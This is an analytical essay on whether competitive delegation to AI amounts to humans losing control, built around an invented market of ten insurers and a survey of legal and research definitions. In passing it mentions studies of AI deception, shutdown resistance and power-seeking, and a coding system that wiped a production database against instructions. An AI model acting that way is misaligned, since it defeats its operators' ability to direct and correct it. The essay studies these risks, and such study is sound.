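# Whether voluntary competitive delegation to AI counts as humans losing control

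## The dispute and the case used to examine it

Companies and governments hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems because the systems are cheap, fast and often good at the work, and also because their rivals have done so. Nobody forces them to follow their rivals, and no machine tricks them into it. Yet many such choices together can produce a result that none of the organisations wanted. Some researchers describe that result as humanity losing control, as in the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step. Others see it as the latest instance of an old human failure to act together.

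An invented case makes the question small enough to inspect.

### Ten insurers

Ten insurance companies share a market. Each uses an AI system that reads claim files, applies the company's rules, and pays or refuses the claims. Each company also employs experienced people who check the decisions and reverse the bad ones. Every company must now decide separately whether to keep those reviewers.

A company that drops its reviewers saves 4 million a year but adds 1 million a year in losses to each of the ten companies, itself included. The losses spread partly because the ten systems make similar mistakes, which go uncaught without reviewers. A reviewer who notices a new kind of staged accident also protects the other nine companies once they hear about it. Reviewers also learn on the job, so a company that stops employing them leaves fewer experienced people for everyone.

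If all ten companies drop review, each saves 4 million a year but bears 10 million in losses, which leaves it 6 million a year worse off than if all ten had kept it. The market as a whole loses 60 million a year. The companies drop review anyway, because dropping it leaves each company 3 million better off, whatever the other nine decide.

Throughout the case, the AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them. They have no aims of their own, hide nothing, and stop when someone switches them off. A "mistake" here means a claim that the system settled as instructed, even though the instruction fitted the claim badly. For example, the system paid out on the staged accident because nobody had written a rule for it.

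The figures are made up, but economists have studied the same structure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI. The workers lose income and spend less, so every firm in the sector sells less. A firm that automates keeps all the money it saves on wages but bears only its share of the lost sales, or one tenth in a market of ten equal firms. An insurer that drops review also bears one tenth of the harm it causes, or 1 million out of 10 million.

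The assumption that the supply of reviewers will shrink is less certain. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a position paper from August 2026 in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that prolonged automation may erode the skills people need to supervise AI. It also describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on more than 20 companies, where workers moved into supervising automated systems and the skills required did not change in a consistent way. So the insurers' case describes something that could happen. The case also depends on the size of the harm. If each company's decision to drop review cost each of the ten less than 400,000 a year, all ten could drop it and still come out ahead.

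### Delegation, pressure and failing together

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make decisions that a person or organisation used to make, with or without later checking. By this definition, the insurers had delegated before the story began. They now choose whether anyone checks the decisions. Checking costs money because one person can only check so much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the idea of "span of control" from management studies, where it means the limit on how much authority one manager can exercise, and uses it to raise the question of how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

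*Competitive pressure* is the loss a firm or state expects if it declines to delegate while its rivals do. For an insurer, this loss is 3 million a year. The loss need not be financial. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives the example of a military commander whose adversary has AI-enhanced command and control. He expects people in every competitive field to cede more and more decisions to AI "because they cannot afford not to".

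A *collective-action failure* occurs when the members of a group, each acting in its own interest, produce an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached together. The insurers' loss fits this definition because each company would prefer that all ten keep review, but each gives up its own.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, distinguishes two kinds of collective-action problem. In a coordination problem, the members of a group want the same thing but fail to fit their plans together, like colleagues who would all gladly follow one standard for disclosing AI use but have never settled on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each member's interest conflicts with the group's. Hila treats the choice between checking AI output and simply delegating as a prisoner's dilemma. The insurers' choice is one too, because dropping review would still benefit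 each company even if the ten chief executives met and learned exactly what the others intended. The common description of people in this position as having "failed to coordinate" can therefore mislead. It applies here only in the broad sense that the companies did not reach an agreement that would hold.

### Two descriptions of the same result

All ten companies have now dropped review. One observer says that humans lost control. Another says that humans failed to coordinate.

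The first observer can point out that people used to decide what happened to a doubtful claim and no longer do. Nobody chose this result, and no single company can undo it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A market with working review was plainly attainable, since the ten companies had it the year before. They would all like it back, but they do not get it. By this account, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, so it does not matter that the software never seized control.

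A weakness of this argument is that it treats the ten insurers as one body with a goal, which ten competitors may never have been. Chin and colleagues do count loose groups, such as a research community, which can set and pursue goals without a leader or formal membership. But a research community has shared ideals and ways of settling its disputes, whereas the insurers share only a preference.

The second observer points out that the software did what each company asked, and that every company could hire reviewers again tomorrow. If a printed table of payouts replaced the AI, saving the same money and letting through the same errors, the 60 million loss would remain. The observer therefore attributes the loss to how the companies interacted.

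Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, formalize this second view mathematically. They study people who each hand their choices to a machine, after which the machines interact. A *control* problem arises when a machine fails to act on its owner's preferences. A *cooperation* problem arises when machines that do act on their owners' preferences still do badly together, as when two self-driving cars each take the road their passengers prefer and meet in a traffic jam. The two problems are independent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there is a game with two players and two options each in which both machines share their owners' preferences perfectly and play without error, yet the only stable outcome is almost as bad as the game allows. (An outcome is stable if neither player would gain by changing its choice alone.) The machines make the choices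 in this model, whereas company boards make them in the insurance market, but in both cases perfect control of each system does not guarantee a good joint result. In the paper's terms, the insurers have a severe cooperation problem and no control problem.

The first observer may still be right, because Sourbut and colleagues use "control" for the relation between one owner and one machine, while the first observer uses it for the relation between people and what happens to them. If two people in a boat each leave the steering to the other, nobody is steering, and their failure to agree explains why the boat drifts. In the same way, the insurers may have lost control because they failed to coordinate.

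Andrew Critch reaches a similar view of a much darker story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines companies that automate their management under competitive pressure until people can no longer stop them and humanity eventually dies out. One can blame this on the combined behaviour of many agents, none of them the main cause, or on the competitive pressure itself, which would have produced much the same ending whichever companies had moved first. Critch says these explanations contradict each other no more than chemical and biological accounts of the human body do. They don't quite match the two in the insurers' case, since both of Critch's already grant that humans lost control. But his example does show that an explanation in terms of separate choices and one in terms of the whole process can both be true.

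Tom Davidson doubts both descriptions, at least as forecasts. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he labels very rough, he objects to equating handing over decisions with losing control. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that truly served them could increase their effective control. He also expects the governments and companies at the front of AI development to reach agreement fairly easily, because they are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. The first objection is right about delegation in general. Insurers whose software made fewer costly mistakes than their reviewers would lose nothing by dropping review, and might reach their goals more reliably. But the insurers in this case are described as losing, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The second objection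 does, because there are only ten companies and they meet year after year.

### Control of what?

Much of the dispute arises because people don't specify what humans would lose control of. They could lose control of at least three things, and the insurers' situation differs for each.

A company controls its AI claims system if the system follows the company's instructions and the company can correct it or shut it down. All ten companies have this kind of control on both the first and last days of the story. Chin and colleagues observe that writing on loss of control is often only about control of the AI system, and that authors often assume that losing this control means losing the ability to shape the world, without showing how one leads to the other. The insurers' case shows that the reverse inference also fails, because they keep control of their software and still cannot get the market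 they want.

An organisation has less control over its results than over its own decisions. An insurer wants to pay valid claims, refuse fraudulent ones and stay profitable. It still sets its own policy and can bring its reviewers back. But of the 10 million it now loses each year, 9 million come from what its rivals did, and it cannot recover that money by acting alone. Whether this amounts to losing control is debatable. Businesses have always depended on decisions they do not make, and an insurer that suffers from a run of storms has not lost control of itself. Unlike storm losses, though, this loss comes from other people's choices, and those people would also prefer to be rid of it.

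The direction of a society is the largest of the three and the hardest to judge, and ten insurers are only a small part of a society. If lenders, hospitals, employers and ministries all stopped checking for the same reason, the question would be whether people together could still decide how such institutions treat them, and change course if they disliked the result. Aguirre thinks that today's familiar cases, such as students and programmers who use AI because everyone around them does, feel like "pressured delegation, but not control loss". He then imagines a chief executive whose AI system repeatedly gives good advice by methods the executive cannot follow, and asks when the human role shrinks to clicking an approval button. No one in the insurance market gives even that approval. But the insurers understand their software well enough, so they are a poor example of Aguirre's deeper worry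 about systems too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

Humans therefore did not lose control of the AI systems in this case, and it is arguable whether they lost control of each company's results. A case about ten insurers cannot settle whether humans would lose control of a whole society.

### What depends on the answer

A regulator who takes "humans have lost control" to be a claim about the AI systems will order tests for deception, reliable off switches and software that more closely follows its owner's wishes. The insurers would meet all these requirements and still lose 60 million a year.

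A regulator who hears that the companies failed to coordinate might call a meeting so they can agree to keep their reviewers. That agreement could also fail, since each company gains 3 million a year by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same weakness in their model, where no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing. Of the six policies they compare, only a tax equal to the harm a firm does to its rivals produces the best joint result. For the insurers, that tax would be 9 million a year on any company without review, although any charge above 3 million would change the decision. But the firms in that model choose only once. Insurers who deal with each other every year can reward restraint and punish defection, and Davidson's second objection rests on the hope that they will.

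Legal duties also depend on the wording. Chin and colleagues report that several AI developers have written loss of control into their own safety policies. Meta considers whether a model can do AI research autonomously or notice that someone is monitoring it. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. These are company policies rather than laws, but a law that used "loss of control" in the same sense would place its duties on whoever builds the model, and it would not apply to the insurers' software, which follows instructions. A law aimed at the collective-action failure would place the duty on the insurers, perhaps as a minimum level of human review. It might also have to permit them to agree on that level, because agreements between rivals about their costs generally draw scrutiny under competition law.

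The two descriptions also assign blame differently. "Humans lost control" makes the loss sound like something that happened to the companies, and it draws attention to the technology and its makers. "Humans failed to coordinate" puts the focus on the ten boards of directors that each signed a decision, and on a regulator that could have set a rule for all of them and did not. Each board can truthfully reply that if it had kept its reviewers, the other nine companies would still have cost it 9 million a year, and it would have missed the 4 million saving.

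## How reports and laws define loss of control

Lawmakers and researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. Most of those who have written one were thinking of the danger that a very capable AI system would resist human correction. The ten insurers' software does not resist correction, so their case shows how far each definition extends beyond that danger.

### Active and passive loss of control

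The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is the first full edition of an evidence review that governments set up after a 2023 summit. It describes a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them. They may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for oversight to be possible or worthwhile, or because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check it. The report adds that competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

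That last remark describes the insurers almost exactly, but the reasons given for stopping oversight fit them less well. Their software's decisions are easy enough to follow. The boards don't especially trust the software, and they drop review to save money even though they know it makes mistakes.

The 2025 definitions also conflict with each other. Bengio defines control as the *ability* to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The insurers have that ability but don't use it, so they have kept control under this definition even though they fit the description of passive loss. The 2025 edition does not settle which should prevail, because after a paragraph on passive loss it turns to active loss, which has received most of the attention from researchers.

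In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the condition about recovery, so that regaining control must now be "extremely costly or impossible". This small change matters for the insurers. Bringing back all the reviewers would cost the ten companies 40 million a year and save them 100 million, but no company gains by going first. One could fairly say that the companies have "no clear path" back, though it is hard to say that going back would be extremely costly.

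The second edition keeps passive loss of control as a category, but a footnote limits the chapter on loss of control to the active kind. The footnote describes the passive kind as broad adoption of AI that undermines human control through over-reliance, and refers the reader to the section on human autonomy, where "similar scenarios are partly discussed". That section is mostly about individuals, covering their skills, their tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, and their attachment to chatbot companions. In one study it reports, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI.

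Bengio and colleagues discuss whole societies only in a few lines about gaps in the evidence. They mention that weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight in critical sectors, and that effects on individuals could accumulate across economic and political systems. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that nobody has good methods for measuring them. The 2026 footnote fits the insurers better than the 2025 description did, because it refers to broad adoption and doesn't require decisions too fast or opaque to follow, but it has much less analysis behind it. The chapter on active loss does mention competition, as a pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards or to use AI in more sensitive places.

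### The wording in laws and research agendas

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote its definition of loss of control in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The definition covers the dangers of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code also lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment with human intentions, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. Every source on the list is a behavior or property of a model, and competition between a model's users is not included. The Code's definition does not cover the insurers, because they can direct, modify and shut down their systems whenever they like.

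Read literally, the Code's definition would cover a single program that ignores its instructions but miss a whole market of programs that follow theirs. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The user could not "reliably direct" the system, so the incident fits the literal definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include anything so minor, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

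In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) should identify, respond to and report. The duty would not fall on the insurers, who use AI but do not develop frontier models. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has a longer definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises it as requiring the AI system to do something wrong: disobey instructions, break established rules, exceed its intended scope, subvert oversight, or behave unpredictably in ways that harm humanity. The paper's own definition also begins with a system that departs from its authorised limits, and the insurers' software does none of these things.

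*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) comes closest to including voluntary competitive delegation. It is a list of research priorities, not a law, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control", and expressly includes cases of "passively ceding control". It adds that loss of control could come about gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and cites the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

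Casper and Mindermann's glossary further supports counting the insurers' case as a loss of control. It defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. This makes control an activity, whereas the 2025 safety report treats it as an ability. An insurer that stops checking claims has therefore stopped controlling its system in an important respect, even though the off switch still works. It remains doubtful whether the insurers lack a clear path back to control, since that depends on how likely ten companies are to reach an agreement and keep it.

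### Severity, persistence and what they leave out

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that officials could use, and built one from scenarios that other writers had described. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They placed these on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started.

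From this they derived three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain, and they do not count it as loss of control. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. Of the 12 scenarios, 8 were bounded and 4 were strict.

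The insurers fit badly here. Their software does not deviate from anyone's intentions. If their figures are in dollars, their combined loss of 60 million a year would take more than 23 years to reach the threshold. On persistence, Stix and colleagues ask both how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to stop the harmful process it began. Anyone can stop the insurers' software in a moment, but the process that keeps reviewers out of work is much harder to stop because it runs through ten separate boards.

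A harm that is mild each year but long-lasting would need to score low on severity and high on persistence. Stix and colleagues could not show such a case, because they used the same cost estimate for both axes. They list cases where severity and persistence differ among the questions for future research.

They also leave human disempowerment out of scope, citing their methodology and the "uncertain nature" of disempowerment. In an appendix, they ask how to quantify disempowerment that does not end in extinction. Their method needs a sum of money for every outcome, and they put extinction at about 544 trillion dollars, partly by adding up the world's wealth. One of their four strict scenarios comes from Leonard Dung's argument about humanity's permanent disempowerment, and they priced it as extinction, which Dung considers its most likely form. Their method has no obvious way to price a society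 that survives and prospers but can no longer change course. The omission is honest and follows from the method, but it is not evidence that such an outcome is unlikely or unimportant.

### Where the definitions divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI must act against the people overseeing it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take the strictest view in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They consider loss of control only from the developer's side, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They study only systems that seek power when nobody intended them to, and exclude loss of control that happens passively or through delegation. The 2025 safety report and the Singapore Consensus both allow for loss of control in which the AI doesn't oppose anyone.

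Definitions also differ on recovery. The EU Code has no condition about it, so a loss of control could last only a few hours. The safety reports and the Singapore Consensus are stricter about how hard control must be to regain. The bounded kind in Stix and colleagues' scheme falls between these, because people eventually contain it. The insurers don't meet a strict condition if it refers to money or technical difficulty, but they may if it refers to the difficulty of reaching agreement.

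The definitions differ most in whether they concern losing control of a system or losing control of a society. Nearly every definition here is about whether people can still manage an AI system. The Singapore passage on gradual change is an exception because it is about institutions. Chin and colleagues define control by whether people can reach their goals, and their definition doesn't mention an AI system.

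| Definition | Does it cover the insurers? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 safety report | Arguably, as passive loss | They stopped overseeing under competition, but could resume |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 safety report | No | The chapter sets the passive kind aside, and recovery is affordable |
| EU Code of Practice | No | They can direct, modify and shut down every system |
| California's SB 53 | No duty on them | The duty falls on frontier developers |
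| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | The software breaks no rule or instruction |
| Casper and Mindermann, Singapore Consensus | Probably, if agreement is out of reach | It includes passively ceding control |
| Stix and colleagues | No | The software obeys, and the yearly loss is too small |
| Uuk and colleagues | No | They exclude passive and delegated routes |

### What a developer's duty can reach

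Suppose one developer supplied the same model to all ten insurers. The developer could test the model for deception and resistance to shutdown, find neither, and truthfully report that no loss of control had occurred. It could also make the model more accurate, which would help because part of the insurers' problem is that their systems make similar mistakes. But the developer does not decide how many reviewers each insurer employs. If ten developers each supplied one insurer, none of them would see the pattern across all ten insurers.

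Moving the duty to the companies that use AI solves only part of this. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where an organisation deploys a system, what it can affect, and what it is permitted to do. They suggest weighing the benefits and risks of reduced human oversight before widening those permissions. An insurer that did this carefully would still drop its reviewers, because it would count only its own tenth of the harm.

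A threshold for reporting serious harm would have the same problem. Each insurer's decision costs the market 10 million a year, which may look too small to report. Only someone who adds up the ten decisions can see the 100 million in losses. In this market, that would have to be a body such as the insurance regulator, with a duty to look at all the insurers together and the power to ask them for figures.

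### The case for a narrow definition and for a broad one

The best argument for a narrow definition is that people can act on it. Uuk and colleagues could judge the quality of 19 studies that tested for eight properties, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated loss of control overall "weakly plausible" on evidence from models available up to mid-2025, meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. Readers can dispute the rating, but they know which properties it covers. A developer whose model fails such a test also knows that fixing the problem is its responsibility.

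A narrow definition also protects the term from overuse. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where officials hear of loss of control so often that they stop listening. If any bad result of using software counted, the insurers would have lost control even if they had used the printed table of payouts instead of AI. Readers would learn little about AI from a definition that treats both cases the same.

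The case for a broad definition is that a narrow one misses slow losses of control. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially beforehand. Excluding slow losses until someone can measure them is also somewhat circular, because researchers have less reason to develop ways of measuring what the standard definitions exclude. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment partly because their method cannot handle it, and the 2026 safety report treats effects on whole societies as speculative partly because nobody has methods to detect them.

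A broad definition of loss of control doesn't by itself provide methods for addressing it. For active loss of control, Casper and Mindermann can point to experiments on whether models copy themselves or resist shutdown. For gradual loss of control, they recommend studying how it happens and having "informed conversations" about keeping meaningful human control over institutions. Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical starting point from safety engineering. In that field, a system can become unsafe even though every part works as intended, because the controls around the parts are inadequate. The insurance market fits this description well. But Barrett and colleagues have worked out their method only for a simple system, and leave systems in which "no single controller exists" for later work.

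The narrow definition is therefore the better basis for duties on developers, who can test and change their own models, but regulators should still monitor the slower losses it leaves out. An insurance regulator could record each year how many experienced reviewers the ten companies employ, what share of doubtful claims a person sees, and which mistakes recur across companies. It could do this without first deciding whether a decline in human review counts as loss of control.

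## How competition produces delegation that nobody wants overall

Each of the ten insurers would prefer a market in which all ten keep their reviewers, but each drops its own. The payoffs alone are enough to cause this, even if every insurer is far-sighted and well informed.

### The insurers' payoffs

Suppose k of an insurer's nine rivals have already dropped review. The figures here are in millions a year, relative to a market where all ten insurers keep review. If the insurer keeps its reviewers, it loses 1 for each rival that dropped review, so it ends at minus k. If it drops them, it still loses k, plus 1 from its own decision, but it saves 4, so it ends at 3 minus k.

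| Other companies that have dropped review | Result of keeping it | Result of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 |

Dropping review is better by 3 in every row, so it is each company's best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice *dominant*. All ten companies therefore drop review and end at minus 6, although they could have had the 0 in the top row if all had kept it.

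The same reasoning applies to other figures. Let b be what a company saves by dropping review, c the loss that its decision causes to each company in the market, and N the number of companies. Dropping review pays for a single company when b is greater than c, because c is the only part of the harm it bears. If all companies drop review, each loses N times c, so they are all worse off when b is smaller than that. The trap therefore exists when c < b < Nc. For the insurers, in millions, this is 1 < 4 < 10. None of them would drop review if it saved less than 1 million, and if it saved more than 10 million, all ten would drop it and be better off.

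Even with the same software making the same mistakes, the number of competitors can determine whether companies keep their reviewers. Suppose the ten insurers merged into two equal companies with the same total business. Each would save 20 million by dropping review but cause 50 million in losses and bear half of them, or 25 million, so both would keep their reviewers. With three equal companies, each would save about 13.3 million and bear about 11.1 million of the losses it caused, so all three would drop review.

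Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people good incentives to oversee it becomes prohibitively expensive. For the insurers, that would raise b. But more reliable software also makes fewer mistakes, which lowers c, and if c falls far enough, the companies lose nothing by dropping review together. The trap is most likely to persist when mistakes are rare enough to make reviewers look idle but still cost the whole market a lot when they happen.

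### How many companies would have to hold out

The insurers can do better than minus 6 without an agreement among all ten. If five keep their reviewers while the other five drop theirs, the five with reviewers end at minus 5. Four are not enough, because they bear the losses from six rivals and end at minus 6. In general, a group that holds out gains if it has more than b divided by c members.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) made this minimum group central to his analysis of the many-player prisoner's dilemma in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He observed that its members can gain from restraint even while they resent the free riders, who gain more. Among the insurers, the free riders are the five companies without reviewers, which end at minus 1. The group's members benefit from forming it, but any one of them could move from minus 5 to minus 2 by leaving.

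The figure of five also assumes that each company that drops review does equal damage. Schelling gives whaling as a case where this kind of assumption fails, because if enough ships hunt without restraint, the rest can get no benefit from holding back, however many of them do. Something similar could happen to the supply of skilled reviewers. Suppose that each of the first five companies to drop review costs everyone 2 million, after which no expertise is left to lose. All ten still end at minus 6 if they all drop review. But a group that keeps review now needs eight members, since its members fall to minus 6 if three rivals drop it. A company gains only 2 million by dropping review while most others keep it, but 4 million once the damage is complete. A charge of slightly over 2 million for dropping review would therefore protect a market that still had its reviewers, but bringing them back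 would take a charge of slightly over 4 million.

So far the companies have chosen only once. If they choose every year, as in the repeated game discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an insurer that drops review while the other nine keep it gains 3 million in the first year. If the others respond by dropping review permanently, it then loses 6 million in every later year. Dropping review first would then be attractive only if the insurer valued next year's money at less than a third of this year's.

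In theory the threat is strong, although carrying it out would also cost the other nine companies 6 million a year each. It works only if they notice the breach. Schelling points out that discipline usually depends on whether people can monitor individual choices or only the total. An insurer could hide a breach by keeping fifty reviewers on its payroll but giving them no time to read the files.

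### Commons, race, arms race or assurance

The prisoner's dilemma is a pattern of payoffs that quite different situations can produce. The insurers' case resembles several of these situations, and the differences between them affect what a regulator should do.

In a *tragedy of the commons*, people overuse a resource they share. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who ruin a common pasture because each gains by adding animals to it. According to Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), these herdsmen face the same payoffs as in a prisoner's dilemma, though Hardin did not use that term. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that avoided this ruin by making their own rules.

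For the insurers, the shared resource would be the supply of experienced reviewers. *人工智能正在改变美国经济增长与就业的关系* (余, 2026), a Chinese commentary on American employment, describes a similar problem. A company saves money by cutting junior posts and hiring experienced people, but if many companies do this, fewer young people gain the experience that all the companies want.

Still, an insurer that dismisses its reviewers stops adding to the pool rather than taking from it. A closer match for Hardin's herdsman would be an insurer that trained nobody and hired its rivals' best reviewers. Economists call the insurers' problem the underprovision of a *public good*, which is something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Warnings about new kinds of fraud are another example. Limiting what each company takes would not produce any new reviewers, because someone has to pay to train them.

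In a *race to the bottom*, companies lower a standard so that rivals cannot undercut them, and once all have done so, none has an advantage. The insurers' figures don't quite fit this pattern, because each company keeps its 4 million saving after the others follow. They would fit if competition forced the companies to pass the saving on to customers. Each insurer would then end at minus 10 million, and the total loss would still be 60 million. But policyholders would gain by paying 40 million less in premiums, whereas nobody gains in the original figures.

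An *arms race* is a contest for relative position. In the 1970s, ice hockey players went without helmets even though they almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots (Taipei Times, 2005). Vanity was part of the reason, but Schelling quotes a report that many players also thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage disappears if their opponents wear helmets too.

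Insurers would be in an arms race if they competed to settle claims fastest. A company whose software paid within an hour would win customers from companies whose reviewers took three days. Once all ten companies paid within an hour, each would have its old customers back, and they would start competing to pay within a minute. Cuts to review end when no reviewers are left, but a contest over speed can continue indefinitely. The insurers in the original example are cutting costs rather than competing for rank, so the arms race model fits them poorly. It is a much better fit for Aguirre's military commander, who has to decide faster than an adversary.

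In an *assurance game*, by contrast, each party prefers restraint if enough others show it. Suppose the companies with reviewers run a private exchange of fraud warnings, worth half a million to each member for every other member. The exchange is worth nothing to a company that is its only member, but with nine other members it is worth 4.5 million, more than the 3 million the company would gain by dropping review. The market can now settle with all ten companies keeping review or all ten dropping it, depending on what they expect of each other.

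If seven of these companies commit to keeping review, each of the other three would gain 3.5 million by joining the exchange, so all three will join. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) analyses decisions about investing in protection against shared risks, and characterises the smallest group that can tip everyone out of a bad outcome in this way. Schelling's group of five makes its own members better off but does not tip the other five, who still do best by staying out.

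| Structure | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commons or public good | Rivals' losses rise when one company stops training reviewers, and that company keeps its saving | A shared training fund, or a charge on companies that drop review |
| Race to the bottom | Premiums fall by about as much as the companies save | A minimum level of review for every seller, including newcomers |
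| Arms race | Spending on speed keeps rising while market shares stay the same | A common limit, with inspection |
| Assurance game | Companies restore review when they see enough others doing so | Published staffing figures, and pledges that take effect once enough companies sign |

It would be most useful to know whether a company would keep its reviewers if it were certain that the other nine would keep theirs. The boards' behaviour is better evidence of this than their answers, because any board would like to be thought willing. A company that drops review while all its rivals still have it is probably not in an assurance game. One that waits for others to move first could be in an assurance game or could just be slow. On the figures given, the insurers have a public-good problem with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so publishing staffing figures would not be enough on its own. But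 the private exchange of warnings changed the game with a benefit of only half a million per member, so a regulator should check for such benefits before designing a tax.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model firms that replace workers with AI. They assume a single sector of identical firms whose tasks are all done by workers at first. AI can do any task for less than a worker's wage, but each additional task is harder to automate than the last. Displaced workers recover part of their lost income through new jobs or public support. Workers spend part of their income on the sector's products, and owners spend none of theirs on them. Wages are fixed, and the firms divide the sector's revenue equally. Every firm knows all of this, and each chooses once, at the same time as the others, what share of its tasks to automate.

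Suppose that automating one more task saves a firm s but reduces spending in the sector by d. With N firms, each firm bears d/N of that loss, so a firm automates the task if s minus d/N is greater than the cost of integrating AI into it. If the firms chose jointly, they would subtract all of d and automate fewer tasks. The excess automation is the difference between the number of tasks they automate separately and the number they would automate jointly.

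The paper's illustrative ratios show how large the gap can be. If the wage for a task is 100 and AI does it for 30, a firm saves 70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the other 70 in the sector, so the sector loses 35. Suppose also that integration costs rise steadily from nothing for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Firms would together do best by automating 35% of tasks, the point where the integration cost equals the 70 saved minus the 35 in lost spending. In a market of ten firms, however, each bears only 3.5 of the lost spending from a task it automates, so it automates 66.5% of its tasks.

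In this example, each firm gains about 1.2 per task in its business compared with no automation, but it would have gained about 6.1 at the joint optimum. Workers lose more income than they would have at the joint optimum, so both groups would prefer less automation. If integration costs nothing and d/N < s < d, every firm automates everything and everyone ends up worse off than at the start, as in the insurers' case. The insurers' condition is the same inequality in different letters.

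The excess grows with the number of competitors, because each bears a smaller share of the lost spending. In the example, a monopolist would automate the optimal 35%, two firms would automate 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms would each automate close to 70%, at which point the gain in profit disappears.

AI that produces more per task also widens the gap between the actual and optimal levels of automation. Each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but when all of them do it, their market shares stay the same and the price falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. AI that is cheaper but no more productive raises both levels by the same amount, so the gap does not change as long as people still do some tasks at both levels.

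#### Why other remedies fall short

An agreement among some of the firms would reduce automation a little. If five of the ten firms in the example set their automation levels jointly, they would each automate 52.5% of tasks, while the other five would stay at 66.5%. Even an agreement among all ten would be hard to keep, because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated. Automation is also costly to undo, so punishing a firm afterwards would not bring the jobs back.

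Workers could bargain for severance pay, which would reduce the excess delegation. But most of the harm that a firm ignores when it delegates falls on rival firms, which then sell less, and the firm's own workers have no reason to bargain on the rivals' behalf.

A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would protect living standards but would not change a firm's return on automating one more task, because it would raise spending by the same amount however much the firms automated. A tax on profits would not change that return either, because it takes the same proportion of profit whatever the firm decides.

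Giving workers a share of profits works better, because they spend some of it in the sector. But no firm would do this voluntarily. In the example, a firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back about five cents in sales, because workers spend half of it in the sector and the firm receives a tenth of that.

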